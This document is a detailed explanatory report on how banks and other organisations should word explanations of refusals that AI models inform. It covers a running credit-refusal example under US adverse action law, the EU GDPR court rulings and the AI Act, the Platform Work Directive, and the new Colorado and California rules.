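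The experiments suggest that the risk is real. Participants in the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues assigned extra responsibility to a person who had done nothing identifiably wrong. Maasland and Weißmüller also cite research in which people affected by a decision blamed whoever carried it out instead of whoever was behind it. For a bank's customer, the person carrying out the decision is the officer on the telephone.

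Saying that "a person decided" can also mislead. If naviHealth's reviewers risked discipline for departing from the projected days, saying that clinicians decided would leave out the people who set the target. The bankers who could not change a refusal were in a similar position. Saying accurately that the bank chose the model and the limit protects both them and the customer.

### Wording that says who decided

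The person passing on an explanation can usually avoid both errors in three or four sentences. Some laws require organisations to disclose the AI's part in a decision, but careful wording matters whether or not such a law applies.

1. Name whoever could have decided otherwise. If an officer weighed the case and had the authority to approve it, he should say "I decided". If the score and the bank's limit settled the matter, he should say "the bank decided".
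2. Say what the AI did and how its output became a decision. Verbs such as "estimated", "ranked" and "recommended" are usually more accurate than "decided". If a rule turned the estimate into a refusal, mention the rule.
3. Say who can change the outcome and how to reach them. If the relayer can correct the data but not approve the loan, he should say so. If nobody will reconsider, he should say that too.

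Suppose the bank lets only its lending review team make exceptions, and the officer who calls Dana says, "Unfortunately the system has declined your application, and I'm not able to override it." The second half is true. But the sentence leaves out the bank, which set the limit, and implies that because he cannot change the result, nobody can. He could say instead:

"The bank refused your application. Its model estimated a 30% chance that you would default, and our limit is 25%. I can't make an exception, but the lending review team can, and I'll give you their number."

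He would then discuss her card balances and recent applications. The new version takes perhaps ten seconds longer to say, and it gives Dana someone to call about the card she has paid off.

The right wording depends on what people did, so one standard sentence will not suit every refusal:

| What happened | What the officer could say |
|---|---|
| The score and the limit settled it | "The bank refused your application automatically because our model's estimate of your risk was over our limit. Nobody has looked at your case individually." |
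| The officer weighed the case and agreed with the model | "I decided to refuse your application. The model rated your risk as high, and your payslips gave me the same concern." |
| The officer overruled the model | "I decided to refuse your application, although the model rated your risk as low. I was concerned about your payslips." |
| An officer clicked "agree" without assessing the case | "The bank refused your application based on our model's estimate. An officer confirmed the result but did not assess your case separately." |

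Few banks would want to send the last of these. A bank embarrassed by it can either give its officers the time and authority to assess cases or stop telling customers that someone reviewed their cases.

Before naming a person as the decision-maker, the organisation should check that he had the information, time and authority to reach a different result, and that he would not have suffered for doing so. How often reviewers depart from the model is useful evidence but can mislead, since reviewers of a very good model should nearly always agree with it. Better evidence is whether reviewers ever acted on something important in the file that the model could not take into account, such as Dana's illness.

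A benefits official who refuses a claim may reasonably fear abuse if named, so the notice can give a job title and a contact point instead. "The bank decided" can also be evasive if it hides an officer's personal judgement. If Chao and Choi are right, customers who hear that people chose the limit will argue more than those who think an impartial machine refused them. The review team will have more work, but some of those arguments will be good.

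Staff may keep blaming the system even after training. Killoran and Park propose treating blame aimed at AI as information about what has gone wrong. They are writing about the public, but their categories also suit staff. "I don't know how it works" suggests that explanations are not reaching the people who need them, as with the Apple Card. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that staff lack authority or a route to someone who has it, as in Arkansas. "It should never allow that" suggests that the organisation should reconsider what it uses the system for. A manager who banned such remarks would stop hearing about problems that staff still had.

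## Writing a credit refusal notice under US law

Dana's bank must also tell her in writing that it has refused her credit, whatever the officer says on the telephone. Two federal statutes govern the letter's contents, and they give the bank much less freedom in stating its reasons than an officer has in conversation.

### Two statutes and one letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress passed it to end widespread discrimination against women and later extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it can either give its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she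 has 60 days to ask for them. Lenders must also give reasons to an existing customer whose credit limit they cut.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the source of the information and applies to anyone who turns a person down partly because of a credit report, including landlords, insurers and employers. They must name the credit bureau that supplied the report and tell the person how to get a free copy. According to guidance reposted by regalert.today, they must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. This keeps Dana from arguing with the wrong organisation. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

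The federal sample forms combine both notices in one letter, which can be confusing. If Dana's bank had also bought a score from a bureau, her letter would contain two lists of reasons, one for the bank's refusal and one for the bureau's score. The lists might only partly overlap, and the bank cannot legally send the reasons for the score in place of the reasons for its refusal.

Congress required lenders to give reasons in order to make discrimination harder, tell applicants what counted against them, and help applicants get lenders' mistakes corrected. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, traces these purposes to a Senate report and a court ruling.

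### What the official commentary requires

Regulation B implements ECOA. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't justify a refusal by saying that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A letter telling Dana only that the computer had turned her down would therefore break the rule.

The official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may cite only factors in that system, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say "age of automobile".

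The commentary requires much less detail about how a factor affected the decision. A lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", so Dana's bank could write "card balances" without adding that they were too high. The commentary also doesn't set a number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the reasons. The commentary describes two methods for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest short. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant gets 75:

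| Factor | Her points | Average among narrow approvals | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 24 | 45 |

She loses most on card balances (15 points) and recent applications (10) when compared with people who narrowly passed, but on length of credit history (25) and card balances (20) when compared with all applicants. A letter giving two reasons would therefore give different ones depending on the method, and either method is acceptable under the commentary. The letter based on people who narrowly passed would help her more, since she could have passed with a credit history almost as short as her own.

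A lender may use any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of one of these methods. The commentary does not specify how similar the results must be, so lenders that use Shapley values have to argue that their method qualifies.

When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. Many decisions involve both a score and a person, and the commentary has a rule for these too. Suppose a bank automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%, provisionally passes anyone below 15%, and has an officer assess everyone in between:

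- An applicant at 30% fails on the score, so the reasons must come from the model.
- An applicant at 10% passes, but an officer then refuses him because his payslips look odd. The reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model also considered some of the same facts.
- An applicant at 20% is in the grey band, and the officer refuses her. The reasons must come from both the model and the officer, preferably with no more than four in total.

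Software that fills in every letter from the model's leading factors would get the second case wrong. The rule also depends on the officer's honesty. If he refused someone because of an accent and recorded "card balances", the letter would be false, but nothing in it would show that. The commentary also does not require the letter to state whether a model or a person decided.

The commentary directly addresses someone passing on a refusal in only one situation, where a third party, such as a car dealer, sends an application to several lenders. The third party may send one notice for all of them, but if the notice gives reasons, it must show which reasons each lender relied on. A lender is not liable for the third party's mistake if the lender supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. No similar provision excuses a lender whose own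 staff misstate the reasons.

### Dana's refusal, from inputs to letter

To write a credit refusal letter, a lender must first identify the factors that drove the model's prediction and then match them to a fixed set of reason codes. Blattner, Stark and colleagues at FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, and Stanford University describe this matching as often automated but based on the lender's own judgements (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023).

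Suppose Dana's bank handles her refusal as follows:

| Stage | What the bank has at this stage | What it has dropped | Does the law allow this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | The February balance on each of her three cards, and the dates of her four recent credit applications | Nothing yet | |
| Grouped factors | Card balances, 14 points; recent applications, 6 points | Which card owed what, and when | Yes, if the group's name is specific and accurate |
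| Reason codes | "Card balances"; "number of recent credit applications" | How much each factor counted, and that neither was enough alone | Yes |
| Letter | The two codes and the credit bureau's details | The 30% estimate and the 25% limit | Yes |

The final letter is accurate, but the bank has lawfully left out two facts that Dana badly needs: it counted a balance on a card she has since paid off, and she could qualify by waiting.

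Her FCRA rights may help with the first, because she can order her free credit report and look up the balance on each card. But if the bureau has updated its file by then, the card will appear as paid off, and she may conclude that the bank knew this when it refused her. To prevent that mistake, the bank would need to include the date of its data in the letter. She would not learn about waiting from either notice.

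Other losses would break the rules. On the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form, the nearest match to Dana's card balances is "excessive obligations in relation to income". The bank's model never used her income, so ticking that box would give her a false reason, much like the one the officer invented. "Level of debt", the category on the officer's screen, is probably too broad. Under Regulation B, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references", and the same care seems necessary with a model that counts only card balances. The bank also could not safely leave out the recent applications. Their 6 points are an average over both orders, but removing the applications from Dana's actual record lowers her score by 8 points, from 30% to 22%, which is under the bank's limit.

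Grouping related inputs can make reasons more dependable, though less detailed. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a complex model with separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two good explanation tools may pick different ones for the same applicant. When the researchers accounted for groups of related inputs, most disagreements between the better tools disappeared. "Late mortgage payments" is less specific than "a payment 60 days late", but the lender has better grounds for giving it as a reason.

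### The two federal circulars

Lenders began to ask how these rules, written for simple scorecards, applied to models they could not easily explain. The CFPB answered in two circulars. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that a lender must still give specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. In effect, a lender that cannot find out why its model refuses people should not use that model to refuse them. Blattner and colleagues note that the circular also told lenders to validate explanation methods that only approximate a model, but did not say how.

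Under the 2023 circular, lenders may not tick the closest reason on the checklist if it is not the real one. They must change the form or write the real reason under "other". In one of the Bureau's examples, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. Even if the lender sees this as a judgement about her future earnings, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where he shops would probably need to name the type of shop or goods, not just write "purchasing history".

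Both examples concern data that applicants would not expect a lender to use. If an applicant is refused because of her profession but the notice says "insufficient projected income", she will probably send proof of her salary, which cannot help. The circular pointed out that specific reasons matter even more because lenders do not have to explain how a factor affected the decision.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). First, it now wanted to issue guidance only when the guidance was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. Second, it was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. Third, it did not consider reliance on the documents a reason to keep them, since guidance is generally not binding.

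The Bureau did not say in the notice that either circular had misread the law. NCLC (2025) concluded that the statutes, regulations and official commentary had not changed, and that lawyers could still use the circulars' reasoning in court. NCLC has an interest in that conclusion because it writes for lawyers who sue lenders, but the legal text supports it. The ban on ticking the closest box comes from Regulation B's appendix, and the 2023 circular only quoted it. Lenders have, however, lost the Bureau's view of harder cases such as professions and shopping habits. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" covers a profession, though it would still have to show that this accurately described what the model scored.

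### The 2026 rule and who enforces the notices

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The main change removed the effects test. Under that test, a lending practice that applied the same rules to everyone could still be unlawful if it harmed one group much more than others, unless the lender had a legitimate need that it could not meet in a less harmful way. The regulation now states that ECOA contains no such test. Lenders still may not intentionally discriminate, or deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex.

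The rule did not change the section on refusal notices. But it may make specific reasons more useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because under the Bureau's reading she now needs evidence of intent. A letter that names her profession, rather than just "insufficient projected income", at least gives her reason to ask why the lender chose a factor that may correlate with sex. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down but, according to NCLC, did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

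Lenders must therefore still comply with both statutes, as well as Regulation B and its commentary, but the Bureau is less likely to take action against violations. It said in 2025 that it would limit enforcement to what statutes require. In spring 2026 it told Congress that its fair lending work now focused on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Banking regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can still act, and applicants can sue.

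In July 2025, two months after the circulars were withdrawn, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, investigators believed that Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu when they refused an applicant. Investigators also believed that the menu at various times lacked some of the factors Earnest's models used, such as the applicant's type of degree and the ranking of her school, and that employees chose another reason when the real one was missing.

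Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that decision. The Dutch intelligence officers were in much the same position with their red squares, except that Earnest's employees were filling in a legal document.

Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. It agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that also covered alleged discrimination and other failings, so the figure does not show what an inaccurate letter alone would cost. Earnest must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. With those records, someone could check a letter against the decision years later.

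### How well explanation tools find the reasons

A complete list is no use if the tool that selects from it picks the wrong factors. Blattner and colleagues tested nine tools, five from technology companies and four that they set up from open-source software. Using real credit records from 2009 to 2017, they selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom they treated as refused because a model had put their chance of default above 10%. Each tool had to name four inputs behind each refusal.

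In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on those four inputs. If the four really explained the refusal, the model should have refused the second applicant too. In the other test, they improved the four inputs and counted how many of the refused applicants would then have been approved. The table shows averages for the more complex models:

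| How the tool chose four inputs | Matching applicants whom the model approved (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values that raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single applicant. On complex models, it did little better than picking inputs at random. On a simple model, the gap narrowed, and LIME did better than Shapley values on the second test, with 16% of applicants approved compared with 9% for Shapley values.

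Two of the tools computed Shapley values but ranked them by size alone, ignoring whether an input had raised or lowered the applicant's risk. They could therefore cite something that had counted in her favour as a reason for refusal. This made a large difference to the results. For these two tools, the model approved between 15% and 24% of the matching applicants. A lender could make the same mistake in a single line of code and send thousands of letters before anyone noticed.

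These results show that good tools exist, but the letters could still be wrong. The researchers had no list of true reasons to check against, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with random or closely related inputs. The company that supplied the data had also hidden the names of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't test how drivers become reason codes, the step where Earnest's process allegedly failed.

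They also did not show letters to any applicants. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools under US lending rules. There also seem to be no good figures on what refused applicants understand from their notices, which is surprising, since lenders have been sending them for about half a century. The sample wording gives some reason to doubt that applicants understand them fully. An applicant who reads "length of residence" has to guess whether she moved too recently, and one who reads "number of recent inquiries" has to know that applying for credit creates an inquiry.

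### Accurate but useless

The main criticism of these notices is that a lender can obey every rule and still tell the applicant nothing she can use. The lender must disclose which facts mattered, but not the decision rule it applied to them. A notice with four short phrases also explains less of the decision as models use more inputs. Blattner and colleagues describe lenders compressing findings about hundreds or even thousands of inputs into four codes.

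Their second test supports the criticism. Even with the best tool, improving all four named inputs would have got only 15% of refused applicants approved on the complex models. Someone who spent a year fixing everything in her letter could easily be refused again. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers changed each input separately, whereas a person who pays down her credit cards improves several related inputs at once. Some applicants were also so far above the limit that no four changes would have been enough. But when the researchers asked companies to design realistic one-year routes to approval, those routes also often failed on complex models unless they involved a great many changes or implausibly large ones.

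Lenders have some good reasons to use broad codes. Blattner and colleagues point out that applicants may understand them more easily than the technical names of a model's inputs. But broad codes also protect a lender's commercial secrets and reduce its legal uncertainty, neither of which helps the applicant.

Short, fixed reasons in a written notice are hard for the person passing them on to distort. The officer who sold Dana a credit card can leave her balances out of a telephone call, but he cannot delete them from a letter that software has already written. Every applicant refused for card balances reads the same words, whether or not the officer liked that applicant. Because Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months, an examiner can compare the letters with the model's output, which would be impossible with an unrecorded telephone call.

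The Earnest allegations show the limits of this defence. A fixed list moves discretion from the officer to whoever writes the list and matches inputs to codes. That person may have motives too, and one bad match affects every applicant it covers. Still, an auditor can check one table of codes far more easily than hundreds of conversations.

The criticism is mostly about what lenders leave out, while the defence is about who controls the wording, so a lender can meet both. It can keep the fixed phrases and have software add the facts behind them. The commentary says that lenders *need not* explain how a factor counted, which leaves them free to do so. Dana's letter could say:

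"We refused your application because our model estimated a 30% chance that you would default, and our limit is 25%. The main reasons were that your card balances were too high ($9,200 in total, as reported in February) and that you had recently made too many credit applications (four). Neither reason alone would have led us to refuse."

This version gives the date of the bank's data, and its last sentence suggests that waiting might be enough. If a bank worries that she would read the letter as a promise to approve her once she had paid off her cards, it could add that a new application would use her latest records and might turn out differently. The bank might also worry that people would manage their accounts to get under the limit. That concern is fair for details that are easy to fake, but the bank presumably wants people to pay off cards and make fewer applications.

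The bank should also prepare the letter before the officer calls. Regulation B's accuracy rule covers the reasons in the notice but may not cover a careless remark on the phone, such as the one about Dana's income. If the officer has the letter in front of him, he can give her the same reasons, and she can check her memory of the call against the letter when it arrives.

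## Meeting explanation duties in Europe and in US states

In the European Union, Dana would usually have to ask for an explanation, but she could learn more than a US refusal notice must contain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in a dispute over a phone contract.

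### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

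The score CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. She could see from this contradiction that something was wrong. If the company had sent her a poor score with the same remark about equal weighting, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this information, the company would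 also have to list scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the law went that far. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. The company could not satisfy this requirement by describing a simpler calculation that it had not used for the refusal, and if that calculation gave a different result from the one it had used, it had to explain why.

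The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. The person must be able to tell which of her data the system used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

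If Dana's bank were in Vienna and had refused her automatically, it could write:

"We estimated a 30% chance that you would default, based on your card balances and four recent credit applications. Without those applications, our estimate would have been 22%, below our limit of 25%."

Dana could see from this that waiting might be enough, which she couldn't tell from the reason codes in her US letter. She still wouldn't know that the bank had used an old card balance. The Court said that people can check their data through a separate GDPR right to obtain a copy, so she should ask for both the explanation and the data.

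The Court did not say which changes a company must describe, so a lender could still pick a convenient one, as Goethals and colleagues warned. A bank could truthfully tell Dana that much lower card balances would have changed the result, without mentioning the applications.

Companies also can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

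The Vienna court had worried that companies would be free to give false explanations if people could not verify them. The expert's list would have addressed this, although few phone customers could make much use of a formula. An authority is better able to check a model, but it may never do so unless somebody complains and persists. Most people would not pursue a €10 contract for the more than five years that passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the Court's answer.

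### When a human decision ends the duty

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid these rules by having an employee read an automated score before deciding. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

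The Court treated the score itself as the decision if the lender drew strongly on it, because otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. The agency would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

This puts the duty on the company that can explain the score, but that company may not know how the score led to a refusal. Dun & Bradstreet could explain CK's credit profile, but the phone operator decided how good a profile it required. A customer may need information from both companies to understand a refusal.

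*SCHUFA* concerned an outside agency, but when a bank uses its own model and officer, the question is whether the officer really decided. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which the Court drew on in CK's case, the officer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who clicks "agree" on every refusal does not meet that standard, so the bank would still owe Dana an explanation of the automated decision.

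Suppose instead that the officer reads Dana's payslips, asks about her illness and has the authority to approve the loan, but refuses it. The decision is no longer solely automated, so Dana probably loses the right to an explanation of the model's logic, though she can still get a copy of her data.

The bank may owe her less of an explanation because he was involved. There is an argument for this, since she now has a person to question and persuade. But his involvement also means there is more to explain. The score may still have influenced him heavily, and he may not be candid about his own reasons.

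### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers many decisions that people make with the help of AI. It has extra rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, select or evaluate workers, or determine eligibility for public benefits, as listed in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Two of the Act's articles divide the work of explaining between the provider and the deployer.

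Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" weaken this last requirement, because a provider could argue that it must describe an explanation tool only if the system has one.

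Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to explain the role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision when an affected person asks. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, the provider must supply what the deployer needs for the explanation but does not have to answer the person's request.

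The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It is therefore most useful in cases that the GDPR leaves out, such as the officer who read Dana's payslips. His bank could say:

"Our model estimated a 30% chance that you would default, which is above our usual limit of 25%. An officer then considered making an exception but refused because your payslips showed irregular income."

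This comes closer to end-to-end faithfulness than an account of the model alone. But Article 86 does not clearly require the bank to say why the model produced 30%. The bank could argue that it explained the model's role by saying that the officer considered the model's estimate. Dana would argue that an explanation is not meaningful if it leaves out the card balances and applications, and she would have the better argument if the estimate had largely determined the decision.

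### Whether the 2026 omnibus postponed Article 86

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules. Most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

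The omnibus that the European Union adopted postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 13, which is in Section 2. It neither amends Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter, nor gives it a new date, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Readers could easily miss this. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates for high-risk systems without mentioning Article 86.

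Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed Section 1, which contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list of systems in an annex, and that credit scoring is already on that list.

The omnibus gives deployers a second argument that is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was in use before the new start date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit model in use today was in use before then. On this reading, a bank that refuses Dana credit in December 2026 does not owe her an explanation under Article 86, although it may owe her one under the GDPR.

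The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. Under the omnibus's introductory text, if a provider has sold one copy of a system before the start date, later copies with the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. How long the exemption lasts for a credit model will depend largely on whether retraining it counts as a significant change in its design. A bank could avoid litigating that question by answering explanation requests now.

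### A person who can discuss the decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) gives people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, a right to an explanation of any decision taken or supported by an automated system, even if they are self-employed. The platform may explain in speech or writing, but it must also give workers access to a contact person, who in effect relays the explanation and can discuss and clarify the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision.

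Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends suspending Marek, a courier, for late deliveries. The directive requires a human to decide on the suspension, and the platform must give Marek written reasons by the day it takes effect. When he calls the contact person, they tell him, "The system shows too many late deliveries," which he already knew from the written reasons.

To clarify the facts, she would need to see which deliveries the system had counted and whether it had allowed for a restaurant that handed over the food late. If her screen didn't show this, she would need to reach someone who could find out. Marek could also ask the platform to review the decision, and it would have to reply in writing within two weeks.

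The directive requires contact persons to have the competence, training and authority needed for this work, but it does not set a course or qualification. The drivers whom Sohn and colleagues interviewed would probably not meet this standard. Training alone would not be enough for someone like the loan officer in Lee and colleagues' study, whose system gave him nothing to explain.

The contact person must be able to discuss and clarify the decision, but the directive does not expressly require that she be able to reverse it. Under a separate provision, the staff who oversee automated decisions must have the authority to override the system, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The directive does not expressly give contact persons the same protection, although one who tells a courier that the software was wrong might need it.

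EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform if her country misses the deadline. She and the platform therefore need to check the national law before relying on these rights.

### Colorado: a description first, reasons in the rules

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The new law covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and essential public services.

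The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an AI system's output affected a decision and was more than a trivial factor, even if a person made the final decision. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the system's deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the part the system played. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

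Colorado's statute does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons for the decision. It leaves the details to the state's attorney general, who published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require specific principal reasons and a description of any human reviewer's role. In one example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as the scores from staff who interviewed her.

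The draft also covers inferences that a system makes about people. If an employer rejected an applicant because software had inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and location, the employer would have to tell her about the inference and the data behind it. If a landlord charged a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, the notice would have to include the score and its sources, the tenant's rental history and credit score.

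However, the draft's examples of specific reasons vary in usefulness. Under the draft, it would be acceptable to state that a decision was based on "the applicant's health condition information", but an applicant could not tell from this which condition mattered or whether the record was right.

Under the August draft, deployers would have no excuse for failing to understand their tools. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that an employer could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if the tool's vendor could not give the main reasons for an individual result. The statute requires developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need for their notices, but it protects trade secrets. A developer that withholds information must tell the deployer, and a deployer that does so must tell the affected person.

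These details may have changed, because the attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The Chamber also wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the compliance date. The statute allows much less time, since the attorney general must adopt the rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

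A lender in Colorado can satisfy both federal and state law with one letter if it contains everything each requires. Dana's letter would need to add how the bank used its model and how she could exercise her state rights. She could have the old card balance corrected, but not the 30% estimate, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. She could also ask for a human review, which the bank must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

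That reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also be able to learn the main factors behind the output. Such a reviewer would be well placed to explain the decision to Dana, but the statute does not require a conversation between them.

The law excludes tools that people use only to summarise, translate or draft information for human review, and it does not treat communicating a decision as a consequential decision in itself. A language model that changed "possible fraud" to "fraud" in a draft letter might therefore fall outside the rules for decision-making systems. Under the August draft, the deployer would still be responsible for the letter, because required notices must be accurate and not misleading.

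### California: an explanation on request

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above about $28 million or those that process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance or public benefits as separate categories.

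As under the GDPR, the rules do not apply when a human really makes the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain score without opening their applications would fail this test, even if the company's records named him as the decision-maker.

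Before a business uses such a system, it must give notice of which kinds of personal information affect the output, how it will use the output and what part a human will play. Afterwards, a person can ask why the business used the system, how it processed their information, what the output was and how that output affected the decision.

This is closer to the GDPR's explanation of a procedure than to a US credit notice, which lists the principal reasons for a decision. A rejected applicant might learn her score and how the employer used it, but still have to work out what counted against her most.

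Businesses must generally let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. Even when people can appeal, the human's task is to reconsider the decision, and the business can give its explanation in writing.

### The duties side by side

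The table gives the main duties under each law. For Colorado, it separates the statute from the August draft rules.

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain | Form | Must a human explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, including a scoring company if the lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | On request, concise and easy to understand | No, but people can usually ask for human intervention |
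| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, clear and meaningful | No |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform | The reasons for a decision that an automated system took or supported | Spoken or written, with written reasons for serious decisions such as suspension | The platform must provide a contact person to discuss the decision |
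| Colorado | The deployer | The decision and the system's role; the draft rules add the principal reasons and any human reviewer's role | Plain language within 30 days; the draft rules require writing | No, but people can ask for human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | The business using the system | The system's purpose, how it processed the person's information, its output and how the business used it | A notice before use and an explanation on request | No, but the business must generally offer an opt-out or a human appeal |

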